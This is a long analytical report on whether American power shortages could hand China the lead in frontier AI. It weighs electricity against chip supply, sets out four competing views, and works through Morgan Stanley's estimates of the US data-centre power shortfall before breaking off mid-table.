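# American power shortages, China's grid and who leads in frontier AI

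## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Companies train and run artificial-intelligence models on specialised chips, which they install by the tens of thousands in data centres. The largest data centres can draw as much electricity as a city. Companies in the United States and China make most of the world's leading models. American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are ahead of Chinese developers such as ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable models at a given time and to the developers who make them. The US and its allies use export controls to limit sales to China of advanced AI chips, and of the tools and memory needed to make them. These controls leave Chinese developers short of good chips. American developers can buy the chips but increasingly struggle to find electricity for them.

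China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the US, according to Yew and Wen (2026), *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*. OpenAI calls China's lead in adding electricity capacity the "electron gap" and has warned Washington that America cannot keep its advantage in AI while the gap lasts. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds some of the largest American data centres, has predicted that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. OpenAI and Musk both need power for their own sites, so they have a commercial interest in alarming the government. But Goldman Sachs also sees an advantage for China. It forecast in November 2025 that China would have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, triple what all the world's data centres were expected to need, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China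 Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*. Chinese state media make a similar argument, and Global Times' *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* suggests that power is the weakness that most limits America.

### The four steps

A gap in electricity does not by itself put China ahead in AI. The argument that it will do so has four steps:

1. Data centres in the United States cannot get enough electricity for what developers plan to build.
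2. The shortage slows the leading American developers.
3. China has power to spare, so the shortage does not slow Chinese developers in the same way.
4. China therefore reaches a given level of AI first, at a date not much later than the one the US would have managed with enough power.

According to the argument, an American power shortage would do more to change which country first builds the most capable AI than to change when it is built. If a shortage held back every developer in the world equally, that AI would come later, and the same country would probably still build it first. A shortage that held back only American developers would delay it only until Chinese developers built it, which would take little extra time if they are close behind.

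Any of the argument's four steps can be false even if the other three are true. For example, American data centres may find enough electricity. *AI energy use*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, includes a December 2025 piece by Anson Ho and colleagues, who think power is less of a bottleneck than most people suppose. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, forecast in October 2026 that data centres would add 50 gigawatts in 2027, and thought the shortage could shift from power to chips.

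The shortage could also be real but hardly slow American developers. They could save scarce power for their most important training runs, replace old chips with ones that do more per watt, do some of the work in other countries, or split a training run between sites. Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI sketched a run that would use 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though they expect developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before trying this.

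Chinese developers may also have trouble, because they lack chips and some of China's spare power is in places poorly suited to data centres. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes data centres in western China that are underused because their builders went where the electricity was and found too few fibre-optic cables, skilled workers and customers. Distance from users matters less for training a model than for running it, because training doesn't require quick responses to users.

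Finally, China could avoid the power shortage entirely and still come second, because its developers start from behind. They also learn from American models, so a slowdown in America would leave them less to learn from and delay both countries.

### From watts to compute

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. A data centre's compute is its number of chips times the performance of each, and its electricity supply limits how many chips it can run.

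Power reaches the site from the grid or from generators on the spot. Cooling takes a share, and transformers and other equipment lose some more. The power that the computing equipment itself draws is the IT power. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total power divided by its IT power. At a PUE of 1.25, a site that takes in 1 gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) has 0.8 GW of IT power. Even that does not all go to the chips that do most of the AI calculation, known as graphics processing units or GPUs, because other processors, memory and networking gear sit beside them. Epoch AI puts the GPUs' share at about 40 percent of all the power an AI data centre uses. The whole chain fits on one line:

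compute = (site power ÷ PUE) ÷ (IT power per chip) × (performance per chip)

"IT power per chip" here includes each chip's portion of the other equipment.

Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the compute of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a working site in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, has 221 megawatts (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt) of IT power and about 123,000 H100e of Huawei-designed chips, or 1.8 kilowatts per H100e. ByteDance may own the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that another campus in the same region has 170 MW and about 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, cooling equipment and its best guess at the chips inside, so the difference between 1.8 and 2.1 may mean little.

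The amount of compute a given power supply can support depends on the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that a large Huawei system does nearly twice the calculation of an Nvidia one on about four times the power. On those figures, Nvidia's system does about twice as much calculation per watt, and the same 221 MW would support roughly 240,000 H100e. A country whose chips do half as much per watt needs twice the electricity for the same compute. World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* reports a lower estimate from Goldman Sachs, which puts Chinese chips at only 10 to 30 percent of the compute per watt of imported ones.

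Performance per watt also improves by roughly 40 percent a year, on Epoch AI's estimate, while the power needed to train frontier models was doubling annually as of 2025. Together, these trends multiply training compute by about 2.8 each year if training runs do not get longer. If a developer got no additional power but kept replacing its chips with the newest ones, its compute would still grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year. So even a severe shortage would slow American developers without stopping them, and the delay is best measured in months.

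### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and firm power

A gigawatt measures the rate at which electricity flows, and a terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) measures the total that flows over a period. One gigawatt running continuously for a year delivers 8.76 TWh.

People often compare the two countries by yearly electricity totals, which can mislead. China's 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours (10,600 TWh) is an average of about 1,200 GW, against roughly 500 GW in the US. Factories, homes and offices already use nearly all of it, so the ratio of 2.4 doesn't show how much power a new data centre could get, or at what hour. Global Times, though confident in China's position, grants that enough electricity over a year is no use unless the grid can deliver it at scale and at once.

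Capacity figures can mislead because a plant's nameplate capacity, the most it can produce under ideal conditions, may be far higher than its firm capacity, the amount operators can count on at any hour. For example, if 1 GW of solar panels averages 20 percent of nameplate output over a year and a 1 GW coal or gas plant averages 85 percent, the panels generate about 1.8 TWh and the plant about 7.4 TWh. The panels produce nothing at midnight, so without batteries their firm capacity is close to zero. The coal or gas plant can burn fuel whenever its operators choose, so it can still supply most of its 1 GW at that hour, after an allowance for breakdowns and repairs.

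The same calculation applies to wind power at Galaxy, a campus that the Chinese energy company Envision is building in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab. Its first two phases should draw 240 MW, supplied by wind farms with a nameplate capacity of 420 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. Wind turbines there average at most 40 percent of nameplate, so the farms would average no more than 168 MW, or 70 percent of what the two phases need. Envision aims for a little over 60 percent. It is adding four-hour batteries, but the rest of the power must come from other sources.

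China's expansion plans are also stated in nameplate gigawatts. Yew and Wen report a target of 1,500 GW of new generating capacity between 2026 and 2030. Renewable sources are to supply two-thirds of the growth, so the increase in firm capacity would be well below 1,500 GW.

### How much capacity each country has

The most widely quoted comparison puts data centre capacity at 56 GW in the US and 24 GW in China. It comes from SemiAnalysis, where Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted more than 1,000 Chinese facilities building by building because published estimates for China differed by a factor of 15. The Financial Times reported both numbers in October 2026, and a Hungarian summary of its article, Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben*, describes the 24 GW as operating capacity. The US figure is for the end of 2026,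 so some of that capacity had not yet opened when SemiAnalysis published in September.

On these figures, the US has about 2.3 times as much data centre capacity as China. The figures include capacity used for banking records, video streaming and web hosting as well as AI, because SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks IT power at the sites of the big cloud companies and at colocation sites, where many firms rent space. The figures also count capacity by location, so China's total excludes the capacity Chinese companies lease abroad, which is about 4 GW according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР*.

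Forecasters expect data center capacity to grow quickly in both countries. According to World Journal's account of the SemiAnalysis count, China has another 20 GW under construction or planned and 30 GW that companies have only announced. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) reports that BNEF, an energy research firm, expects the capacity of equipment in active use in China to more than double in five years. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) forecasts that the US will remain well ahead in installed capacity through 2030.

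Measured by electricity use, however, the two countries look nearly equal. Global Times cites about 170 TWh for Chinese computing centres in 2025 and about 192 TWh for American data centres in 2024. The American fleet has grown a lot since 2024, which explains some of the mismatch with the capacity figures. But 170 TWh is an average draw of 19 GW, which looks high for a 24 GW fleet with many half-empty buildings. The Chinese total probably includes cooling and smaller server rooms that SemiAnalysis leaves out.

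The relevant measure for a race in AI is AI capacity alone, which is much harder to find. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres worldwide and looked for public evidence of AI use, such as AI chips on site or very dense, liquid-cooled racks. They found 13.8 GW of AI capacity in 2024, 9.2 GW of it in the US. From published expansion plans, they projected 35.3 GW in the US and only 2.5 GW in China by 2030, a ratio of 14 to 1. A Stanford count of AI data centres, regardless of size, gave a ratio of about ten to one for 2025, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*.

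The figure of 2.5 GW for China in 2030 is almost certainly too low. Xie and colleagues can include only what operators disclose or what a site's recorded features suggest. They marked sites where they found no evidence of AI as "unresolved" and left their capacity out of the total. Three campuses in Inner Mongolia show how much might be missing. Epoch AI expects the VNET site to reach 700 MW of IT power in 2027 and the Horinger site to reach 351 MW in early 2028, and Envision plans 800 MW at Galaxy by the end of 2027. Together that is about 1.85 GW, three-quarters of the figure for the whole country. Chinese operators disclose little. Everlyn and colleagues point out that the largest tenant files no annual report with American regulators and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange.

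The American lead over China in watts of AI capacity is probably between 2.3 to 1 and 14 to 1. The lead in compute is larger, because the chips in American data centres do more computation per watt.

### Delay, lag and dependence

Whether an American power shortfall would give China the lead in frontier AI depends partly on the delay it causes, measured as the number of months it sets back the leading US developers. The shortfall is the gap between the power that planned data centres need by a given date and the power they can get by then. A large shortfall could still cause a short delay if developers find ways around it.

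Lag is the number of months by which China's best AI developers trail the leading American ones. Better chips would shorten it, and tighter export controls might lengthen it.

Dependence is the fraction of a US delay that also delays China, because Chinese developers learn from US models. If dependence is zero, a US delay doesn't slow China at all, so China gains the full length of the delay on the US. If it is one, China slows by as much as the US and never catches up, however long the shortage lasts. For values in between, China takes the lead only if the part of the delay it avoids is longer than its lag behind the US.

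## Four views of who gains from an American power shortage

Analysts disagree about how an American power shortage would affect the country's lead over China in AI. Some expect it to put China ahead. Others think China has too few good chips to take advantage. A third group doubts the shortage will slow American developers much, because companies with so much money at stake will find the power somehow. A fourth expects American companies to keep the lead by putting data centres in other countries.

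The views overlap. For example, the Atlantic Council (2025), a think tank in Washington, has asked for both tighter chip controls and more power for American data centres, which makes sense only if chips and electricity both matter. Many of the most outspoken commentators sell chips, buy power or want something from a government, so their confidence is weak evidence, though their reasoning may still be good.

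### Electricity will put China ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. From the growth of AI training clusters (groups of chips that work together on one model), he projected that a single cluster would draw 100 GW by about 2030, more than a fifth of American electricity production at the time he wrote. He expected power to become the tightest limit on supply, ahead of chips. He argued that China could already make usable chips, so the contest over the largest clusters would depend on who could build fastest. China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the US had in total.

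Aschenbrenner thought the US had enough natural gas to power the clusters at home if the government cleared regulations out of the way, and he did not conclude that China would win. He has since founded an investment fund that buys shares in companies supplying the AI build-out, so he gains if other investors come to share his expectations. Some of his critics accepted the point about power. *The Leopold Model*, a reply to the essays, opposes a faster American push as too dangerous, but agrees that the US would have to fix its power problems before it could benefit from one.

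In *The 19th-Century Technology that Threatens AI*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Azeem Azhar credited America's lead in AI to its scientists, entrepreneurs and risk capital, and argued that keeping it would depend on electricity. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Goldman Sachs had warned that the strained American grid could choke the AI industry's growth. The article also cited Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, who had just toured China's AI hubs and wrote that people there "treated energy availability as a given".

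OpenAI made its case for the "electron gap" in October 2025, when it told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 while the US had added 51 GW. The phrase recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, claimed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, although the US had more. China does lead in building new power plants, but OpenAI's figures are for nameplate capacity, and wind and solar made up more than four-fifths of China's additions that year.

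OpenAI wanted the country to build 100 GW of new capacity a year, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity*, which argues that data centres should pay for the power plants and grid equipment they need. In September 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had set a lower target of at least 100 GW of new firm capacity within five years, which he said the US needed to keep its lead in AI. Warwick Powell, who reports this target in *The 100 GW Mirage*, doubts that the country can meet even that.

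Other developers make the same case. Anthropic expects the American AI industry to need at least 50 GW by 2028 and warns that the energy system isn't equipped for such growth after two decades of nearly flat demand. Like OpenAI, Anthropic will buy a lot of that power.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, and mentioned its cheaper energy and lighter regulation. He softened the remark within hours, saying that China was nanoseconds behind. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, quotes him saying more mildly that "we need more energy". Huang has two commercial reasons to talk this way. Nvidia can't keep selling chips to American customers who lack the power to run them. It also wants to sell to China, and the case for banning those sales weakens if electricity decides the race.

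At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk said that electrical power was the main limit on the use of AI, and that companies might soon be making more chips than they could switch on. He made an exception for China because its electricity supply was growing so fast. Musk's company Tesla sells solar panels and batteries, which become more valuable in a power shortage.

Some Chinese analysts agree with the American pessimists. A November 2025 analysis by Weijin Research, translated by Ma (2025), found that both countries need huge amounts of electricity for AI but that America's problem is simply a shortage. In the same post, Ma advertised a tour of China's energy industry for investors and executives. Chinese state media, such as Global Times, have a different motive, because a story in which America runs out of power makes China's system of government look good.

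### Why the power shortage might outlast the chip shortage

China is short of chips, so an American power shortage doesn't automatically favour it. People who expect China to win therefore also argue that a country can buy, smuggle or learn to make better chips within a few years, whereas power plants and transmission lines take longer. On this view, China would solve its chip shortage while the US was still short of power.

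Maryam Cope, an associate of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a detailed version in CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*. For decades, she explains, engineers could shrink transistors and lower their voltage at the same time, so chips became faster without becoming much hotter. Voltages stopped falling in the mid-2000s. AI developers now get much of their extra computing by running more chips at once, and that takes more electricity. Cope proposes "Watt's Law" as a rule of thumb for this period. AI capability grows with the power available, multiplied by the efficiency with which the whole system uses it. She measures efficiency in tokens per joule, where a token is a word or part of a word that a model produces, and a joule is one watt for one second. For a single data centre the rule comes down to this:

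tokens per second = power in watts × tokens per joule

Cope thinks China can make up for weaker, less efficient chips by linking more of them and using more electricity, because equipment half as efficient produces just as many tokens with twice the power. Export controls then become "cost taxes" rather than "hard stops", and she regards them as a way to gain time while America builds.

Cope also cites ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. ASML told investors in 2024 that energy use could limit the training of AI models. She treats this as a striking admission from a company so central to chip-making. But ASML also gains from the worry, because chipmakers need its machines to make more efficient chips. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity limits American computing more than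 chips or data do.

Pessimists have plenty of evidence that the US is slow to add power. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that a new power source took an average of five years to connect to the American grid in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers now take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. By one estimate they cite, the US added only about 50 GW of firm capacity between 2000 and 2023. As recently as 2000, China generated only a third as much electricity as the US. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* estimates that building new American capacity can take up to a decade.

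Who gains depends heavily on whether the US gets enough power before China gets enough adequate chips. If, for example, China needed four years to get the chips and the US needed seven to get the power, China would have both for three years before the US did, and Chinese developers could overtake American ones. If the US needed only three years, it would have the power before China had the chips, and China's electricity advantage would not matter. Cope gives no date by which Chinese chips will be good enough or plentiful enough. Watt's Law also has no term for the number of chips, as though any country with spare power could get the hardware to use it.

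### Chips keep the US ahead

People who think the US will stay ahead start from that missing term. Spare electricity produces no computing without a chip to run it through, so a country's compute depends on whichever input runs out first:

compute = performance per chip × the smaller of (chips available, chips the power supply can run)

If a country has chips that need 5 GW and a grid that could spare 50 GW, it has 5 GW of AI computing, and doubling its spare power would not add any. Guests on the podcast Limitless said that the US and China have opposite limits, because China is short of chips but has all the power it needs, while the US is slow to build.

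The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, makes the case at length in *Why America Wins*. Its researchers write that the need for energy is "downstream" of the need for chips. They estimate that in 2024 the US had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. They expected these shares to stay much the same through 2027, even if smuggling continued. They also estimate that export controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which in 2025 were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies. Together, these estimates suggest that Chinese companies were buying roughly a sixth as much new compute, too little to close the gap.

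Cope argues that China can make up for weak chips with cheap electricity. But weak chips also use up factory capacity. The AI Futures Project notes that a large Huawei system needs about twice the silicon wafer area, and twice the memory, to match an equivalent Nvidia system. Abundant power makes such a system affordable to run, but it doesn't help factories make twice as many wafers, and Chinese factories already have trouble with output.

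Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, fits this reasoning. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Horinger has about 81,000 H100e, which implies somewhat more than a million at Colossus 2. Inner Mongolia has electricity to spare, so the gap is more likely to come from a lack of chips or money than a lack of power. One site is weak evidence about a whole country, though, and China may have larger ones that nobody has found.

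Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in December 2025 that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia and that Washington should keep its export controls. The newsletter Faster, Please! reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also sees the race as a contest over compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry about the American power supply, but they write that China has more than enough electricity and land to run every chip it can plausibly make.

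#### How China could narrow the gap

The AI Futures Project puts China only three to six months behind America through 2028, even though America has five times as much compute. The gap is small because the group compares individual projects, not whole countries. American chips are spread among many companies, so the leading American developer might have 15 to 20 percent of the world's advanced compute. In the group's scenario, the Chinese government gathers two-thirds of China's compute, or 10 percent of the world's, into one national effort. The leading American project would then have only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of its Chinese rival.

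If China pooled all of its 15 percent of the world's compute, the American leader would have at most a third more and might have no advantage. The group's calculation also assumes that the American company can power its chips. If the company could switch on only half of its 15 to 20 percent share, it would have 7.5 to 10 percent in use, no more than the Chinese project. So a severe enough power shortage could reverse the result even if all the group's chip estimates are right. Its researchers think this is unlikely by 2027 or 2028 because they expect the US to be able to assemble enough capacity.

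Other critics of the scenario pointed to China's large supply of scientists and engineers. The AI Futures Project replied that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, even using AI systems to increase top-quality research staff a thousandfold speeds up progress only about 25 times. By that estimate, having two to four times as many human researchers would help China only slightly.

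The group expected the decisive period to come in 2027 and 2028, when AI systems would begin to speed up AI research itself. If that happens in the 2030s instead, its researchers concede that China will be in a strong position on both chips and energy. They think China could make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the controls are loosely enforced, but that strict enforcement might delay this until the late 2030s. An American power plant started in 2026 with a five-year wait for a connection would open in 2031. So if enforcement stays loose, both countries' shortages could ease at about the same time, which makes it hard to support or refute the claim that China will solve its problem first.

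The AI Futures Project does not sell chips or electricity. Its researchers worry most about misalignment, the risk that powerful AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and would prefer the United States and China to stop racing. But they also want stricter chip controls, and the argument that chips decide the race helps their case.

### The US will find the power

Other researchers question the shortage itself. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues asked, in the title of an article for Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whether almost everyone was wrong about America's power problem. The newsletter carries its authors' opinions, not necessarily the institute's. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide that Epoch AI updated in July, Nikita Ostrovsky (2026) writes that American electricity production will "probably" keep up with data centres.

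American electricity generation has barely grown for decades, which alarms pessimists, but Ostrovsky points out that demand has barely grown either. The average inflation-adjusted price of electricity has stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. If the US had been unable to build power plants, prices would have risen as customers competed for scarce supply. On this reading, the US built little because nobody needed more, so its record is weak evidence of what it could do for customers in a hurry. China has shown that it can build quickly, but it also had a reason to, because its industry needed the power.

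The second part of the argument is that AI developers will pay far above the usual price for electricity. Chips and servers make up most of the price of an AI data centre, while electricity is a small part of its running costs, and a developer that has committed tens of billions of dollars to chips will not want to leave them idle. SemiAnalysis estimates that a power plant to run a 1 GW data centre off the grid costs about $5 billion, and that a company selling access to its models could earn as much as $100 billion a year from that gigawatt. At that rate, the site's revenue would match the cost of the plant in less than three weeks. SemiAnalysis concludes that paying double for a plant that can be built sooner is an easy decision.

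Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a lower estimate. In their model, a 100 MW data centre that rents out its chips initially earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $24 billion a year per gigawatt. Even at that rate, revenue equals the cost of SemiAnalysis's power plant in under three months. The estimates differ partly because SemiAnalysis counts a developer's revenue from its models, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues count revenue from renting out chips. Neither comparison includes the price of the chips, but that price strengthens the case for getting power quickly, because each month without it leaves expensive hardware ageing or delays a developer's plans.

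In the same model, a one-year delay takes about $550 million off the roughly $10 billion lifetime value of a 100 MW American data centre. Doubling the price of its electricity takes off $441 million. So a company should be willing to pay at least double for power if it can open a year sooner.

Developers do seem to be behaving this way. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) counts more than 130 GW of proposed on-site generation in the US, and finds that builders choose their equipment for speed even though generating on site costs more than grid power. According to SemiAnalysis, many leading developers are planning sites of 5 GW or more in Texas that would generate their own electricity. Ostrovsky gives the example of xAI, which installed gas turbines and got a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days. However, proposals cost little to make, and many will never become power plants. SemiAnalysis also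 sells its data to people who invest in this equipment, so it benefits when they take the boom seriously.

Levitt and Giuffre, of the data company S&P Global, expect data centres to need more power than the grid can generate and deliver, but they don't conclude that the demand will go unmet. They expect suppliers to charge more for power they can provide quickly, or at the hours and places where the grid is weakest. The National Center for Energy Analytics, which criticises efforts to replace fossil fuels, thinks gas can meet the demand within two to five years.

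#### Using the grid the country already has

Some analysts think that much of the power data centres need already exists. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the problem is getting electricity to data centres, not producing it. Utilities build enough plants and lines for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, so a lot of capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that cut its use during those hours could connect without waiting for new plants.

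Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US could free up 76 GW if data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent, equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. Goldman Sachs recommends something similar in *Bridging the Gap*, arguing that companies can pause or reschedule much AI work more easily than other computing. The bank is therefore among both those who fear the shortage and those who offer a way around it. A post from the Council on Foreign Relations also questions, in its title, whether America needs a massive energy build-out for AI. Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be cutting their use this way if it were easy.

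If these researchers are right, the delay to American developers would be short, and China's spare electricity would matter little whether or not China had good chips. But their argument from cost depends on developers being able to get power sooner by paying more. One developer can do this by outbidding a rival for a gas turbine, but the rival then waits longer. The industry as a whole gets more power only if manufacturers make more turbines or developers find other equipment that works.

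### American companies could build abroad

Some American developers may find it quicker to build abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that without faster growth in power generation, most AI training may have to happen outside the US, even if the government reserves most of the country's AI power for training. It bases this on evidence that dividing compute about equally between training models and running them is most economical. For example, the industry might need 100 GW worldwide, half of it for training, while the US can supply 30 GW. If 20 GW of that went to training, the remaining 30 GW of training, or 60 percent of the total, would have to happen abroad.

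Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the American lead over China in AI computing "fragile". In 2025 the US had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, and China had 14 percent. But American grid capacity is short, voters dislike data centres, and legislators in several states have proposed bills to block new ones. Developers have got around these problems by moving to friendlier states, but legislators have proposed such bills even in Georgia and Oklahoma, which used to be among the friendliest.

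They also built a financial model that compares what a company would earn from a 100 MW data centre in each of ten countries, taking account of building costs, taxes, electricity prices and the time each project takes to open. The United Arab Emirates comes first and the US second, mainly because projects open fastest in those two countries. If American projects took a year longer, the US would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A shortage that delayed American sites by a year would therefore give companies a strong reason to build elsewhere.

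The authors warn that the model relies on many contestable assumptions. A 100 MW data centre is also too small to train a frontier AI model today, and China isn't among the ten countries. The ranking can show where American companies might go, but not whether going there would keep them ahead of Chinese developers.

Moving data centres abroad would leave American companies in charge of the chips and models. An American data centre in Kenya or Britain is still largely an American operation, the authors point out, and the host doesn't automatically control the models that a company trains there. The host would also need regular updates from the company to keep its systems competitive. But a host government can tax a data centre, inspect it, demand local partners and regulate what it does. American companies could therefore stay ahead while the American government lost some of its influence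 over them.

The location of these data centres also matters. Gulf states have money, energy and governments that can override local opposition, and they are eager for the business. But they also have close ties to China, and the region is dangerous. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. The authors want American companies to spread their sites among democratic allies instead. The US, its main allies and India together generate far more electricity than China. Cope also suggests that energy-rich allies could be ideal partners, although she thinks power will decide the race.

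Chinese companies can also build abroad, where they already lease about 4 GW. But if companies build abroad because of a power shortage at home, American companies would need to do so more. Export controls may also keep Chinese companies from using the best chips in some of the same countries.

### Where the views part

Nearly everyone in the four groups accepts that China has more electricity than it can currently use for AI, that the US has more and better chips, and that American data centres face long waits for a grid connection. They disagree about how much those facts matter, and for how long.

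The views differ on how large the American shortfall will be and whether developers can build around it. The pessimists point to the years it takes to connect a power plant to the grid. Ostrovsky and SemiAnalysis expect developers to bypass the grid because they would lose money by waiting. Who is right determines how long the delay will be, and the other questions matter less if it is only a few months.

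OpenAI's 429 GW is a national total, so it doesn't show how much of China's new electricity can reach AI data centres when they need it. That matters less to the AI Futures Project and to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, because they think China will run out of chips first.

The deepest disagreement is probably over whether China can use that power without the best chips, because extra electricity helps China only if it has more chips than it can already power. Cope thinks China can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. The AI Futures Project thinks it can't make enough chips until the 2030s.

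Would American companies move abroad quickly enough, and would their lead still count as America's if they did? A company that wants to be first may not mind whether it trains a model in Texas or Abu Dhabi, but the US government might care a great deal.

Who gains also depends on when AI systems begin to speed up their own development. If that happens within the next couple of years, the country with more chips today has the advantage. If it takes until the 2030s, China has time to make its own chips and the US has time to build power plants. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether there will be a decisive moment at all, arguing that AI has no clear finish line and that competitors will copy whatever the leader achieves, as the Soviet Union did when it ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. If so, how long the first country stays ahead matters as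 much as which country it is.

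## How large the American power shortfall is, and whether developers can build around it

The most widely quoted estimates of the American power shortfall come from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which has revised them several times since November 2025. Its figures for 2028 range from about 1 GW to 70 GW. Some measure the gap before developers try workarounds (ways of getting power sooner than an ordinary grid connection allows), and others measure the gap that would remain afterwards.

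### Morgan Stanley's subtraction

In November 2025 the bank's analysts, led by Stephen Byrd, estimated that American data centres would need 69 GW through 2028. Data centres under construction accounted for about 10 GW of that and the existing grid could supply another 15 GW, according to 自由財經's *2028年美電力缺口需「44座核電廠」補填*, a Taiwanese news report. The rest was the shortfall:

69 − 10 − 15 = 44 GW

*Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025) then lists faster sources of power: 15 to 20 GW from gas turbines, 5 to 8 GW from Bloom Energy's fuel cells, and 5 to 15 GW from building data centres beside nuclear plants. The fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it. Another 10 to 15 GW could come from bitcoin mines, warehouses of computers that earn the digital currency. Developers want these sites because the larger ones already have grid connections. Even with all these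 sources, the bank expected a shortfall of about 13 GW, roughly a fifth of the need.

The 13 GW shortfall seems to be the cautious end of the bank's range. *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?* (Waggs, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter, quotes the odds that Byrd's team gave each workaround in June 2026, which were 90 percent for turbines, fuel cells and bitcoin mines and 75 percent for nuclear sites. Multiplying the low end of each workaround's November range by those odds gives 31 GW of added power and leaves a shortfall of 13 GW. Using the middle of each range leaves less than 4 GW.

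The bank estimates the need from chip shipments rather than developers' announcements. According to Waggs, for the June version the analysts divided the number of AI chips due to ship each year by eight to get the number of servers, multiplied that by the rated power of a typical Dell server, and added 10 percent for storage and more for cooling. They assigned about 60 percent of the world total to the US, which came to 67.6 GW through 2028. They then subtracted three-quarters of the 19.8 GW under construction and, as before, 15 GW from the grid, which left a gap of about 38 GW before workarounds and between 1 and 11 GW after them.

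By September the gap after workarounds had jumped to 32 GW, or 34 percent of the need, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain*. Much of the increase probably comes from the bank changing the equipment it assumes. In the June calculation, an eight-chip server with Nvidia's Rubin chips draws 14.7 kilowatts, or 1.8 per chip. Nvidia also sells the chips in cabinets of 72 that draw about 234 kilowatts, or 3.3 per chip. The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley cuts US global computing share forecast to 55 pc* reports that the analysts attributed the larger deficit to these cabinets. In the same revision they cut their forecast of the American share of the world's computing from 60 to 55 percent, and the two changes offset each other.

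On 26 October the bank again raised its estimate of the power needed, from 97 to 116 GW. Scenari Economici's *Allarme di Morgan Stanley*, an Italian account of the study, says the analysts had previously left out storage, networking and other parts of the server cabinets, as well as growing demand from data centres that don't do AI. They also allowed for chips running at 75 percent of full load. Scenari Economici gives a shortfall of 70 GW before emergency measures, 43 GW after measures in the US, and 38 GW after moving some computing to Asia.

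The measures it lists seem at first to add up to much more than that, because they include 19 GW from converting "old telephone exchanges". These are almost certainly the bitcoin mines from the bank's earlier lists. The figures fit together if the bank had already subtracted the mines to reach 70 GW, and if its figures for construction and the grid had not changed since June:

| Step | GW | Left to find |
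|---|---|---|
| Need through 2028 | 116 | 116 |
| Data centres under construction | −15 | 101 |
| Existing grid | −15 | 86 |
| Converted bitcoin mines (19 GW at 85% odds) | −16 | 70 |
| On-site gas turbines and engines (22 GW at 90%) | −20 | 50 |
| Fuel cells (6 GW at 90%) | −5 | 45 |
| Sites at nuclear plants (3 GW at 70%) | −2 | 43 |
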